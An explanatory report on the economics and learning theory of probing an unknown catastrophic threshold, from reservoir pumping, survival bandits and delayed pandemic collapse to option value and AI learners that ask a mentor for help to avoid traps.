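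Groeneveld and colleagues found that a manager who discounts the future more heavily experiments less, whereas in the reservoir example the impatient owner takes the larger probe. Patience favours experimenting when mistakes can be repaired, because the losses come now and the better decisions come later. If a mistake is final, an experiment risks the whole future for an early gain, which appeals more to an impatient manager. Experimentation does not steadily rise or fall with the cost of repair. One likely explanation is that a manager facing trivial repair costs would pollute heavily even with nothing to learn, while one facing enormous costs would find experimenting too expensive.

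None of this makes a crossing less likely. The manager expects to cross, perhaps repeatedly, and can afford to.

### When a budget absorbs the losses

Computer scientists have studied an intermediate case called the survival bandit, a multi-armed bandit in which the player starts with a budget. Gains add to the budget, losses reduce it, and the game ends only when nothing is left. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) gives the example of a drug trial in which an ethics committee decides in advance how much harm to patients will end the trial.

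Small steps can reduce the risk of ruin in this setting. Consider an option that wins one unit half the time, loses one unit 40 percent of the time and otherwise changes nothing. Someone who plays it indefinitely from a budget of one unit goes broke with probability 0.4 / 0.5, or 80 percent. Someone who starts with nine units has to fall by one unit nine times over, so the probability is 0.8 to the ninth power, about 13 percent. Staking a ninth of the starting budget each time instead of all of it therefore cuts the risk from 80 percent to about 13 percent.

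This depends on the player staying in the game after a loss and having favourable odds, so that later gains tend to make up for the loss. The reservoir meets neither condition. Small bets were so bad for the gambler at the roulette wheel because his odds were unfavourable. A successful probe does give the reservoir's owner more water, but extra water from earlier years doesn't help the reservoir survive a crossing.

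The player does not know which options have good odds. Riou and colleagues propose a cautious method that divides the budget equally among the options and stops using any option that has lost its share. The player then goes broke only if every option loses its share. A refinement restarts the search with larger shares once the budget has grown enough, so the player explores more with a larger budget.

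They tested both with three options and a budget of nine units. The first option is the one just described. The second is safer, winning 10 percent of the time and losing 5 percent. The third loses more often than it wins. In 200 simulated games of up to 20,000 rounds, the basic cautious method went broke in 5.5 percent of games, and the refined one in 4.5 to 8 percent, depending on when it restarted the search. Two standard methods did worse. One, which gives extra credit to rarely tried options, went broke in 10 percent of games. The other, Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with the probability that it is the best, went broke in 30 percent.

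The differences among the cautious methods mean very little. With three units for each option, the chance that all three options use up their shares is 0.8³ × 0.5³ × 1, or 6.4 percent, and the refinement adds almost nothing to it. In 200 games, chance alone could easily produce anything from 4.5 to 8 percent. The first standard method's result is high enough to suggest a real difference, but only Thompson sampling's result is clearly different.

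*Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (Veroutis and Godin, 2024) reports a second test in a harsher environment, where players had eight options and a budget that stayed close to zero. After 500 rounds, only about 20 percent of players using standard methods were still playing. Methods that took ruin into account raised this to between 35 and 75 percent, depending on how heavily they penalised ruin. These methods replayed each option's past results many times, in random order, to estimate what would happen if the player kept choosing that option to the end.

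Even with no special penalty for ruin, this nearly doubled the average final budget, from 0.81 to 1.49, because a bankrupt player earns nothing more. A simpler rule that explored less whenever the budget was low kept 20.4 percent of players in the game, barely more than the 19.5 percent for the ordinary version. The improvement came from estimating how likely each option was to cause ruin, which the player could do only because every round produced another sample.

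The survival bandit is therefore a good argument for small steps when failures are small, frequent and informative. The argument weakens as the budget shrinks towards the size of a single loss, because the first failure may then end the exploration before anyone can use what it revealed.

### When experience accumulates

In the reservoir problem, an owner who stays at the same level for another year learns nothing, and so has no reason to wait. Laiho, Murto and Salmi (2025), in *Gradual learning from incremental actions*, drop the premise that waiting teaches nothing. Their main example is a new technology that may be good or bad for the people who adopt it. Adoption is irreversible, but people adopt at different times, and everyone can observe how earlier adopters are doing.

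Each adopter goes on producing evidence for as long as the technology is in use. Problems emerge over time, and reliability statistics improve. The evidence is noisy, so people update their belief that the technology is good a little at a time. Write q for the share of the population that has adopted it, x for the probability that it is good, and σ for the amount of noise. The belief then changes according to

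dx = (√q / σ) x(1 − x) dw

where dw is a small random shock. The factor √q / σ is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. It doubles when the number of adopters quadruples, and the public then needs only a quarter of the time to gather the same amount of evidence. The factor x(1 − x) means that beliefs change most when people are very unsure, and hardly at all when they are nearly certain.

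A planner who wants the best outcome for everyone can increase adoption now, which speeds up learning and improves later decisions, or wait and make the present decision with better information. Laiho and colleagues point out that this conflict disappears if each adoption produces all its information immediately, because waiting then reveals nothing more.

The best plan requires more confidence for each further level of adoption, so new people adopt only when confidence reaches a new high. If confidence rises to 70 percent, adoption expands to the level that 70 percent justifies. If confidence then falls to 60 percent, expansion stops until confidence passes 70 percent. Existing adopters keep producing evidence during the pause, which can raise confidence enough for expansion to resume.

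The planner tends to adopt more when confidence is low, and less when it is high, than if nobody learned anything. At low confidence, the planner wants some early adopters because they produce evidence. Wide adoption would already be justified at high confidence, but the planner holds some of it back for the chance to learn more first.

People who decide for themselves move more slowly than would be best for the group, because they count the benefit of waiting for evidence but not the benefit to others of the evidence they would produce. The gap is especially wide when the technology for learning is good, because others then gain more from early adopters, and each person has more reason to let someone else go first. Laiho and colleagues see a similar problem in Rob's model, where firms considering a market of unknown size prefer to let others enter first.

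This may be the most persuasive case for gradual expansion, because it gives a reason for both the small steps and the waiting between them. But the danger is different. A bad technology harms the people who have adopted it, so stopping at 5 percent adoption spares the other 95 percent. It is also equally bad at every level of adoption, so what happens to the first 5 percent is evidence of what would happen to everyone else.

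A threshold breaks that connection. If a technology is harmless until half the population uses it and disastrous beyond that point, the first adopters can use it safely for decades without revealing where the threshold is. An owner who keeps pumping at a safe level doesn't reveal it either, unless the harm, or some sign of it, can appear late.

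## The case for pausing and resuming when harm is delayed

Salt water moves slowly through rock. An owner who has pumped too hard may keep drawing fresh water for years before any salt arrives, and until then a ruined reservoir looks like a sound one. A year without salt therefore no longer proves that a new level is safe, only that it is somewhat more likely to be.

Liski and Salanié build their model on this gap between the triggering of a catastrophe, when the activity crosses the threshold, and its occurrence, when the loss arrives. They compare the decision-maker to a skater on ice that gets thinner away from the shore. The first crack is the triggering. The ice holds for a while longer, which gives the skater time to turn back, and when it breaks, the damage depends on how far the skater still is from the shore. The decision-maker is worse off than the skater in one respect, because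 the decision-maker does not observe the triggering.

The main real-world example is the Greenland ice sheet. Its melting will speed up greatly past some level of warming, but the effect lags so far behind the warming that nobody can tell whether the world passed that level in the 1970s or has yet to reach it. A planner in this position has to decide how much further to probe and how to prepare for a catastrophe that may already be on its way.

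### The legacy of earlier probes

Liski and Salanié use the word "legacy" for the probability that past actions have triggered a catastrophe that has not yet occurred. To calculate it, they assume that, once triggered, a catastrophe has a constant chance α per year of occurring, so the average delay is 1/α years.

Let M be the highest level so far, and a(x) the number of years since the activity first passed the level x. If the threshold is at some x below M, a catastrophe has been pending for a(x) years, and the chance that it would hold off for that long is e^(−α a(x)). The probability of getting this far without a catastrophe is

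p = [1 − F(M)] + ∫ e^(−α a(x)) f(x) dx, with the integral taken over all x below M.

The first term covers thresholds the activity has not reached, and the integral covers those it has crossed without consequences so far. The legacy, π, is the integral's share of the total:

π = 1 − [1 − F(M)] / p

Suppose the reservoir's owner knows that 0.2 is safe, thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 1, and expects an average delay of five years. The owner has now reached 0.4 and seen no salt. The legacy depends on how the owner reached 0.4.

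| How the owner went from 0.2 to 0.4 | Legacy today |
|---|---|
| In one leap, just now | 25% |
| Steadily over the past ten years | 13% |
| In one leap, ten years ago | 4% |

A recent rise leaves a larger legacy because its effects have had less time to appear. While the owner tries nothing new, the odds that a catastrophe is pending shrink at the rate α, so here they halve about every three and a half years.

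We need to know α to judge how reassuring the silence is. With an average delay of fifty years instead of five, a leap made ten years ago still leaves a legacy of 21 percent. Liski and Salanié cite climate scientists who expect delays in the climate system to hide the true nature of the problem for decades. They also assume that the delay is unrelated to where the threshold lies, which they admit is for convenience.

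### Two levels to compare

When a catastrophe follows immediately, a planner who starts low should raise the stock until the benefit of a slight increase, g(Q), equals the expected damage, h(Q) D(Q). The delay makes the damage less costly, because it arrives later. If δ is the yearly discount rate, a loss that arrives after a random delay counts for only a fraction k of the same loss today, where

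k = α / (α + δ)

With α = 0.2 and δ = 0.03, k is 0.87. The level at which probing should stop, if the planner somehow knows that past actions have triggered nothing, is now the Q_E that satisfies

g(Q_E) = k h(Q_E) D(Q_E)

The other benchmark, Q_D, is the best level for a planner who knows that a catastrophe is certainly coming. This planner has no threshold left to fear, so the hazard rate drops out. What matters is how much worse the catastrophe will be if it strikes when the stock is slightly higher, which is the slope of the damage, D′(Q):

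g(Q_D) = k D′(Q_D)

Both levels lie at or below Q_N, the target of a planner who faces no catastrophe. Which of the two is higher depends largely on whether a smaller stock makes the catastrophe less damaging. If the damage is the same at every stock level, D′ is zero and even a planner who is sure the catastrophe is coming should aim for Q_N. If the damage rises steeply with the stock, Q_D is low and that planner should bring the stock back down.

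### When a larger legacy brings more probing

The first theorem of Liski and Salanié applies when Q_E is below Q_D and the planner has not yet reached either. The stock then never falls. It rises to a level between the two and stays there for good, and at that level

g(Q) = k [(1 − π) h(Q) D(Q) + π D′(Q)]

The right side is an average of the two expected losses, weighted by the legacy at the time of stopping. The condition gives Q_E when the legacy is zero and Q_D when it is one. Q_D is higher, so a planner who thinks a catastrophe is probably on its way goes further before stopping, which Liski and Salanié call fatalism.

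They illustrate this with a pandemic. The stock is the number of people infected, in arbitrary units, and the planner weighs economic output against deaths. Too many infections may cause the health system to collapse. If it does, output falls from 1,000 to 950, the death rate doubles and the planner loses control of the disease. The benchmarks below assume an average delay of five units of time.

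| Situation | Infections to aim for |
|---|---|
| No catastrophe is possible | 300 |
| A catastrophe is certainly coming | 110 |
| Past actions have triggered nothing | 50 |

The delay alone makes a modest difference. If the collapse came immediately, the last figure would be about 42.

The legacy makes a larger difference. In the model, a planner who starts with 32 infected stops at a level of about 60 if the legacy is zero at the start, and about 81 if it is one half, as it might be after a sudden surge. On stopping, the first planner faces a 24 percent chance that a collapse is pending, and the second a 65 percent chance. Neither has learned much by then, because the whole rise takes less than one unit of time.

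When a disaster is probable, the planner allows more infections in order to produce as much as possible before a collapse. At 50 infected, lost output accounts for five sixths of the damage from a collapse, and having fewer patients when it comes would not save any of that output. Once infections have stopped rising and time passes without a collapse, the legacy fades, but the planner does not let them rise again, because their level is already above the one at which probing is worthwhile for a planner with nothing pending.

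### When a larger legacy brings retreat

The second theorem covers the opposite ranking, with Q_D below Q_E. It assumes that the best plan is not certain to trigger the catastrophe and stays below Q_N. The stock's final level does not depend on the legacy. If the highest level so far is below Q_E, the stock ends up at Q_E. If it is already above Q_E, the stock returns to that maximum and goes no higher.

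The legacy affects only the path the stock takes. If the legacy is large enough, the planner first reduces the stock to limit the damage from any catastrophe that may be coming. While the stock is below its old maximum, the planner tries no new levels, so the legacy shrinks. Each year without a catastrophe weakens the case for keeping the stock low, and the planner lets it rise again.

In the second pandemic example, planning starts late, with 230 infected. That is also the number a planner would choose with no catastrophe to fear. Liski and Salanié find that the best policy begins with a complete lockdown, relaxes it gradually and eventually lets infections return to 230. Solving the model with their numbers gives these paths:

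| Legacy at the start | Length of complete lockdown | Lowest number infected | Time until infections are back to 115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | 29 | 14 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 15 | 25 |
| 90% | 2.6 | 14 | 36 |

The average delay is again five units of time. A larger legacy lengthens the complete lockdown only slightly but slows the recovery much more, because the planner needs many more quiet periods to be reassured.

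Liski and Salanié put the same value on a life in both examples, although they describe this second planner as one who cares mainly about preventing deaths. The main difference is what follows a collapse. In the second example, infections then grow almost as fast as the planner discounts the future, so the deaths add up to an enormous present cost, and each infection avoided beforehand saves far more than in the first. A planner who revises the forecast of what a collapse would do may therefore move from fatalism to lockdown without valuing life any differently.

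This example also makes retreat unusually attractive. Liski and Salanié showed in the appendix to a 2023 version that retreat can be worthwhile only if

π > (δ/α) × g(Q) / [D′(Q) − g(Q)]

At 230 infected, g is zero because the last few infections bring no net benefit even without a catastrophe, so the smallest legacy is enough to justify a lockdown. A planner starting from a lower level would lose some net benefit by retreating, and would need a stronger reason to do it.

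Strictly speaking, the pandemic planner never resumes probing, since infections never go above 230. Probing can resume only if the old maximum is below Q_E. Suppose Q_D is 20, Q_E is 50 and the stock has recently shot up to 40. A planner with a large legacy may cut the stock towards 20, wait, let it climb back to 40 and only then resume probing, by trying the untested levels between 40 and 50.

The same division appears in the example of a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide the world can emit without triggering a catastrophe. Each unit emitted is worth u₁ and adds v₀ to the damage a catastrophe would do. If u₁ is greater than k v₀, the planner should emit at the maximum rate up to some date and then stop. A larger legacy postpones that date, and above a critical legacy the planner never stops, which makes the catastrophe certain. If u₁ is less than k v₀ and emissions have already gone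 past Q_E, a planner with a small legacy should hold the total where it is. A planner with a large legacy should reduce the total as fast as possible, later bring it back to its old maximum and then hold it there. With v₀ twice u₁ and k at 0.87, a legacy counts as large above 57.5 percent. Reducing the total may be hard, because it would mean taking more carbon dioxide out of the air than the world puts in.

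Liski and Salanié suggest that different beliefs about the legacy may explain why the Nordic countries responded so differently to Covid-19. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, held that nobody could contain the virus. Liski and Salanié interpret this as belief in a large legacy and a reason to keep the economy open. They attribute the strict early measures in Finland and Norway to belief in a small one. This fits their theorems only loosely. Under the first theorem, a planner with a small legacy stops the rise in infections sooner but never pushes them down. Under the second, a strict lockdown is called for when the legacy is large. To explain leniency in Sweden and suppression in Norway, one probably has to assume that the two countries also disagreed about how much fewer infections would help.

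Delays can cause pauses even when nobody fears a catastrophe. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) models a research race in which results arrive some time after the investment. The competitors alternate between periods of declining investment and periods of no investment. These breaks disappear if the lag is short enough, and with no lag the competitors invest steadily until they lose faith in the project, then stop forever. Liski and Salanié report a similar cycle for a single research planner, who pauses because earlier work may already have succeeded, in which case more work would be wasted.

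### When nobody can turn back

Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, remove the option of retreat. In their model, activity at rate x brings a payoff of ζx − x²/2 and adds to a stock that can never shrink. The payoff is highest at x = ζ, the rate someone would choose if they ignored the future. Nobody notices when the stock passes an unknown threshold, but from then on a catastrophe that ends all payoffs is possible, with a constant chance Δ per unit of time.

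Only complete inactivity keeps this stock from growing, and inactivity earns nothing. If there is a highest possible threshold, the decision-maker always passes it in the end, so the choice is only about how fast to get there. Guillouet and Martimort find three influences on the pace:

- The irreversibility effect slows activity down, because every unit brings the decision-maker permanently closer to the danger.
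- The pseudo-learning effect slows it further. Survival suggests that the threshold is still ahead, and so that there is still something to protect.
- The end-of-support effect speeds activity up when the stock approaches the highest possible threshold. By then the decision-maker has almost certainly crossed the threshold already, and caution no longer protects anything.

In the numerical example, ζ is 2, Δ is 1 and the discount rate is 0.01. If the threshold is certain to be at 10, activity starts at 0.59 and falls to 0.20 just before the stock reaches 10, after 24.7 units of time. Activity then jumps to 2 because there is no threshold left to avoid.

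Now suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the decision-maker was past the threshold from the start, and a 10 percent chance that the threshold is at 10. Activity starts at 1.85, close to the maximum, because there is probably nothing to protect. As time passes without a catastrophe, the chance that the threshold was already crossed falls to one half after 2.2 units of time and to about 6 percent after 4.9. From then until the stock reaches 10, activity is lower than at the same time on the path where the threshold is known for certain.

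The decision-maker in Guillouet and Martimort's model slows down after good news, while the lockdown planner relaxes the lockdown. The planner had cut back to reduce the damage from an expected disaster, and good news removes the reason to do so. In Guillouet and Martimort's model nobody can reduce the damage, so expecting a disaster is a reason to hurry that good news takes away.

The size of the late rise in activity depends on the prior. In the example with two possible thresholds, the end-of-support effect raises the last rate before the stock reaches 10 by only about five parts in a million, because an early crossing is very unlikely given survival to that point. With a continuous prior, the effect can be large. Activity climbs back to ζ as the stock nears the highest possible threshold. If the decision-maker noticed the crossing immediately, activity near that point would be a tenth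 of ζ, with the same discount rate and Δ, because a decision-maker who had come that far without crossing would know that the threshold was just ahead.

### A cap for pessimists

A single planner can track how long the world has survived and adjust, but a new government may ignore the evidence its predecessors gathered. *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) studies a series of office-holders who each observe the current stock but start from the same fixed belief, that the threshold has already been crossed with probability p. The correct probability at the start of the process is q.

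If p is greater than q, the office-holders are too pessimistic, which makes them reckless in the same way as the fatalistic planner. They also ignore that a slower start would allow more time to learn from survival. Guillouet and Martimort prove that a cap on activity at the start then improves welfare, provided the higher of the two possible thresholds is either near enough or far enough away. They present this as a foundation for the precautionary principle, the idea that people should avoid potentially harmful actions until they have good assurance of safety. If p is less than q, the same formula can imply a minimum level of activity instead.

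Here the precautionary principle restrains people who think disaster has probably already begun, whereas it is usually invoked against people who think a danger is remote, so it does not support the usual argument. The proof considers a momentary cap, so it shows that the cap helps but not by how much. There is some reason to expect the improvement to be small. An earlier version of *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2023) concludes that decision-makers who cannot observe past actions err on the side of caution, with only minor effects on welfare. Another early version finds that an initial restriction is best when an early crossing is unlikely, because decision-makers would otherwise increase their activity too quickly. The case for a cap therefore depends a good deal on what office-holders fail to see and which way this biases them.

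### Why Diekert reaches a different conclusion

Diekert also considers a delayed catastrophe and concludes that the owner of the reservoir should still probe in the first year or never. He points out that the owner cannot change steps already taken. If those steps have a chance h_t of causing ruin this year, the effect is the same as extra impatience, which lowers the discount factor from β to (1 − h_t)β. The owner's beliefs about untried levels stay the same.

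This argument is very short, and it leaves a doubt. The chance of ruin now varies from year to year, so the owner's effective patience does too, and a spell of impatience might seem to justify a second probe. But the comparison between one step and two still works. As before, going directly from s to x, instead of pausing for a year at m, gains u(x) − u(m) in the first year. If the threshold lies between m and x, which has probability P, going directly also brings ruin a year sooner and so costs one year's payoff of u(x). Write B for the average discount on that lost year. The direct route is better if

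u(x) − u(m) > B P u(x)

The second step can gain at most u(x) − u(m) a year forever, and its expected loss is equivalent to B P u(x) a year forever. The step is worth taking only if the first amount exceeds the second, and in that case the direct route is better. This holds for any delay, fixed or random, that does not depend on the step.

Diekert is therefore right about his own model, which conflicts with Liski and Salanié's because the two differ in what remains after ruin. His ruined reservoir yields nothing, however much the owner was pumping when the salt arrived, so cutting back while ruin is pending gives up water without reducing the loss. An owner who was sure of ruin would pump as much as possible, so Q_D is as high as it can be and the first theorem applies. That theorem has the same pattern as Diekert's result, with a rise, no retreat and a permanent stop. As Diekert acknowledges,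 the delay still affects the size of the probe, because a loss matters less the later it comes.

The starting points also differ. Diekert's owner begins at a level that is certainly safe, while the planners who retreat inherit a legacy of past activity that may already have exceeded the safe level. As the case of the fatalistic planner shows, this legacy justifies retreat only if the damage also depends on the level of activity when the catastrophe occurs.

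Damage that depends on how far the activity overshot the threshold can justify small steps, but it does not by itself justify pausing, because cutting back afterwards does not undo the overshoot. Liski and Salanié note that if the loss depended on the highest level ever tried, their planner could not reduce it.

The case for pausing and resuming therefore depends, for each danger, on whether cutting back now would make a catastrophe already on its way less harmful. For a health system it very likely would, since fewer people would need a bed when the hospitals failed. For the reservoir it would help only if a higher water table saved some of the fresh water once the salt had started to move.

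## The case for learning without taking the risk

In all the plans described so far, the owner of the reservoir learns about the threshold by pumping more. There may be safer ways to learn, such as having a geologist drill test wells or asking someone who has managed similar aquifers for decades. If that information is already on its way, or the owner can get it by asking, it seems foolish to risk the reservoir for it.

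### Waiting for news

Arrow and Fisher gave the economic argument for waiting in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a parallel one the same year. Both arguments concern an irreversible decision, such as clearing a forest, when people will know more later about whether it was a good idea.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* works through such a case. A forest kept for good is equally likely to be worth 320 or 60, depending on how valuable its genetic material proves to be. Leaving it standing for now and clearing it later is worth 140 in total either way. A commitment today to keep the forest forever is therefore worth 190 on average. Waiting is worth 230, because the owner can keep the forest in the good case and clear it in the bad one. If clearing it today is worth 200, an owner who compares only the two permanent commitments will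 clear the forest, although waiting is worth more than either.

Dasgupta (2017), in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*, reduces the argument to one condition. Clearing the land brings a net benefit of B₀ now. Next period, cleared land will bring either a loss, B_x, with probability p, or a gain. If the owner could undo the clearing, a positive B₀ would be reason enough to go ahead. If not, the owner should clear now only if

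B₀ + p B_x / (1 + r) > 0

where r is the discount rate and B_x is negative. The possible gain does not appear, because an owner who waits can still clear the land when the news is good. Waiting makes a difference next period only when the news is bad. The extra amount that clearing must earn today, −p B_x / (1 + r), is the option value of keeping the forest. It does not depend on any dislike of risk.

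This proof covers cases where benefits rise in a straight line with the amount of land cleared, or where the choice is all or nothing. The reservoir fits neither case, because the owner can choose a step of any size and each extra unit of water adds less benefit than the one before. Economists have disagreed about whether the prospect of learning should make people more cautious in such cases. Several published conditions under which it should, and some concluded that it often would not. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, replied that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so caution can still be right where they fail. They found two real exceptions but thought them unlikely to matter much in practice. People also seem to behave as the theory recommends. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility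 Effect*, report that their experiment strongly supported Henry's prediction that people who expect more information will commit less today.

### A free test for the reservoir

The following example is original to this report but uses Diekert's square-root payoffs and uniform prior, with β at 0.8 and a safe level of 0.2. Without a test, the owner should probe to 0.4. Now suppose a free test will reveal the threshold in k years. From then on, the owner can pump right up to it without risk.

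If the owner moves to a level x this year and holds it until the test, the plan is worth

√x + L_s(x − s) × [ (β − β^k) / (1 − β) × √x + β^k / (1 − β) × m(x) ]

Here m(x) is the average of √T over all thresholds above x, which for this prior is (2/3)(1 − x^1.5) / (1 − x). The first term is this year's water. The bracket contains the water used between then and the test, followed by the water used once the threshold is known, and the owner gets both only by surviving the step. Setting the derivative to zero and putting in the numbers gives the best level:

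x = (6 − 5 × 0.8^(k−1)) / (15 − 5 × 0.8^(k−1))

For k = 1 this is 0.1 and for k = 2 it is 0.18. Both are below the level the owner already has, so the owner should not probe at all.

| Years until the test | Best level before it | Risk of catastrophe | Value of the best plan | Value of staying at 0.2 until the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0% | 3.482 | 3.482 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0% | 3.233 | 3.233 |
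| 3 | 0.237 | 5% | 3.043 | 3.034 |
| 5 | 0.305 | 13% | 2.821 | 2.747 |
| 10 | 0.372 | 21% | 2.614 | 2.403 |
| No test | 0.4 | 25% | 2.530 | 2.236 |

The test reduces what a probe can gain much more than what it can lose. A successful probe provides extra water for only k years, because after that the owner would have found the right level anyway, but a crossing still ruins the reservoir forever. With three years to go, the best probe adds only 0.3 percent to the value of staying put, and an owner who ignored the test and went to 0.4 would do worse than one who waited.

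Diekert's owner is also very impatient. With a β of 0.95, the owner should stay at 0.2 and wait for any test at most 12 years away. The limit rises to 67 years with a β of 0.99.

The test does not change the best time to probe. If a probe before the test is worthwhile, the owner should do it in the first year, because each year of delay leaves less time to enjoy the extra water. An earlier test always means a smaller probe, or none, so the prospect of learning makes this owner more cautious, as Narain and colleagues would expect.

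All of this depends on the information arriving whatever the owner does. Diekert's original owner learns only by pumping, so the two pieces of advice do not conflict. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* finds that the reason for caution can disappear when only an irreversible commitment, such as releasing genetically modified organisms, produces the information. Economists who disagree about how soon to adopt AI partly disagree about whether the information would arrive without adoption.

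Waiting must also be safe. As the OECD points out, a government that postpones controls on greenhouse gases avoids spending money it can't get back, but warming continues in the meantime and may be irreversible too.

### The price of a guarantee

Computer scientists have often wanted a learner that is certain to do well eventually in any environment. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) showed that such a guarantee is dangerous.

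The learner repeatedly chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and it is never reset. The environment can be any whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including one full of traps. The learner's value at any moment is its expected future reward, discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A learner is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between its value and the best value attainable from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the average of that gap over time shrinks to zero with probability 1.

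This is a lenient standard. A learner that has fallen into a trap still meets it by making the best of the trap.

The theorem's one assumption about the actual environment is that the learner's value never approaches 1, so there is no prospect of near-perfect rewards forever. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption "No Heaven". If it holds, then for any event, a strongly optimal learner will with probability 1 either make the event happen or lose access to it. An event is accessible if the learner keeps encountering a recognisable kind of situation in which a fixed course of action would cause the event, within a set number of steps, with at least some fixed probability. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal learners, because it covers only opportunities that keep making up a positive share of all steps.

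If the event is the learner's own destruction, the learner eventually either destroys itself or becomes unable to. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They concede that the word would be odd for a chess program, which could never destroy itself, but any advanced agent in the real world that could no longer harm itself would have lost much of its power to act.

In the proof, a hypothetical learner has tried some course of action 50 times and will never try it again. One possible environment has looked exactly like the real one so far, but in it the 51st attempt leads to perfect rewards forever. The learner is required to do well in that environment too, and nothing it has observed rules that environment out. It must therefore try again, and the same reasoning applies after the 51st attempt and every later one. If each attempt carries a 1 percent chance of destruction,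 the learner has a 63 percent chance of destroying itself within 100 attempts and a 99 percent chance within 500.

An owner who stops at 0.4 never finds out whether 0.5 would have been safe, and so may miss out on better results forever. The only way to guarantee against that is to keep raising the level.

A learner that acts on a prior, as Diekert's owner does, can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions, one of which always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, with an even chance that the step never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the learner tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will never give a reward rises to 102 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the learner never tries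 it again.

The theorem therefore counts more against a standard of success than against exploration. It doesn't predict when the disaster would happen, and it assumes that the learner treats every environment a computer could describe as possible. It might not apply to a learner that could rule some of them out in advance. Still, the standard seemed modest, and Cohen and colleagues report that all existing learners that meet it explore in this way, even where the No Heaven assumption fails.

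### Letting someone else explore

Their alternative is a learner called Mentee, which never explores by itself. Instead, it sometimes hands control to a mentor and watches, and it is more likely to do this the more it expects to learn. Its prior contains only finite uncertainty, which limits how much it can learn, so the probability of handing over control falls to zero. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor. The proof assumes that Mentee's prior includes the mentor's policy and that Mentee's discounting does not make it look ever further ahead.

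Cohen and colleagues tested a simplified version of Mentee on a grid of 100 squares. Some squares gave rewards, and others were traps that took away 30 points at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise wandered at random. Over 20 runs, three asymptotically optimal learners explored until they fell into traps. Mentee did better on average than all three and its mentor, while handing control to the mentor on about 7 percent of steps. The mentor's exact knowledge of the traps made this a favourable test. Mentee also has no general guarantee of safety. When acting on its own beliefs, it can still destroy itself by wrongly applying what it has learned to a new situation.

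*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* concentrates on safety in a setting where, in each round, a learner sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of an action is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, which the learner never observes. The product of all the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round. The learner's total regret is the mentor's probability of doing so minus its own. The aim is for both this regret and the share of rounds spent asking to approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

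Without further assumptions, if the learner asks the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds, there are environments in which the mentor is perfectly safe and the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky, as decided by a separate coin toss. A wrong choice carries at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe. A learner that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds can find the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. It will guess wrong about 450,000 times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

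The learner can do much better if it knows that the mentor follows some rule from a class that is simple enough to learn. In the paper, the class can meet either of two standard tests of simplicity. The first is finite Littlestone dimension, which means that a good learner can predict the rule's answers with a limited number of mistakes, even if an adversary picks the situations. Even simple cut-off rules, which prescribe one action below some level and another above it, fail this test. The second is finite VC dimension, a weaker requirement, which means that beyond some number of situations, the class can no longer produce every possible pattern of answers. This is enough here only if the situations arise with enough randomness.

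The method combines prediction with a check for unfamiliar situations:

1. The learner keeps a list of candidate rules, each with a weight, and picks one at random in proportion to the weights. The rule proposes an action.
2. The learner searches its record for a similar situation in which the mentor took that same action. If it finds none close enough, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do. Otherwise it follows the proposal.
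3. Every so often, at random, it asks the mentor anyway and reduces the weight of any rule that gave the wrong answer.

The weights reduce the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits how bad each one is. Neither would be enough alone, but together they push the total risk towards zero.

The check works only under an assumption called local generalization. Under this assumption, using the mentor's action from one situation in another increases the risk of catastrophe by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the two situations. A sharp threshold makes this hard to satisfy. Suppose two aquifers look almost identical, but one fails above 0.40 and the other above 0.39. A level of 0.40 is safe in the first and catastrophic in the second. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, a spot on an X-ray whose risk jumps at 3 millimetres, and answer that a good description would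 not treat spots just below and just above that size as similar. This is true, but whoever designs the description must already know a good deal about where the danger begins.

### From staying safe to doing well

A learner can avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful, so in 2025 Plaut and colleagues extended the method to a learner that also seeks high rewards. The learner's actions determine which situations it meets next, and some cannot be undone. They compare the learner and the mentor from the same starting point, and each then faces the results of its own choices. A learner that goes to Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven therefore has enormous regret, whereas the standard that Cohen and colleagues criticise would count it as a success.

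The algorithm hardly changes. Plaut and colleagues prove that any method that reliably avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Over T rounds, the shortfall is at most T + 1 times the bound on the learner's total excess risk. If that bound shrinks towards zero, so does the average shortfall per round.

Staying alive is usually not enough to do well. It is enough here because the learner never sees the payoffs, so its guarantee has to hold for every definition of catastrophe that fits the assumptions. One such definition is ending up in situations the mentor would have avoided. A learner that is safe under every such definition must stay close to the mentor's path, and so collects similar rewards.

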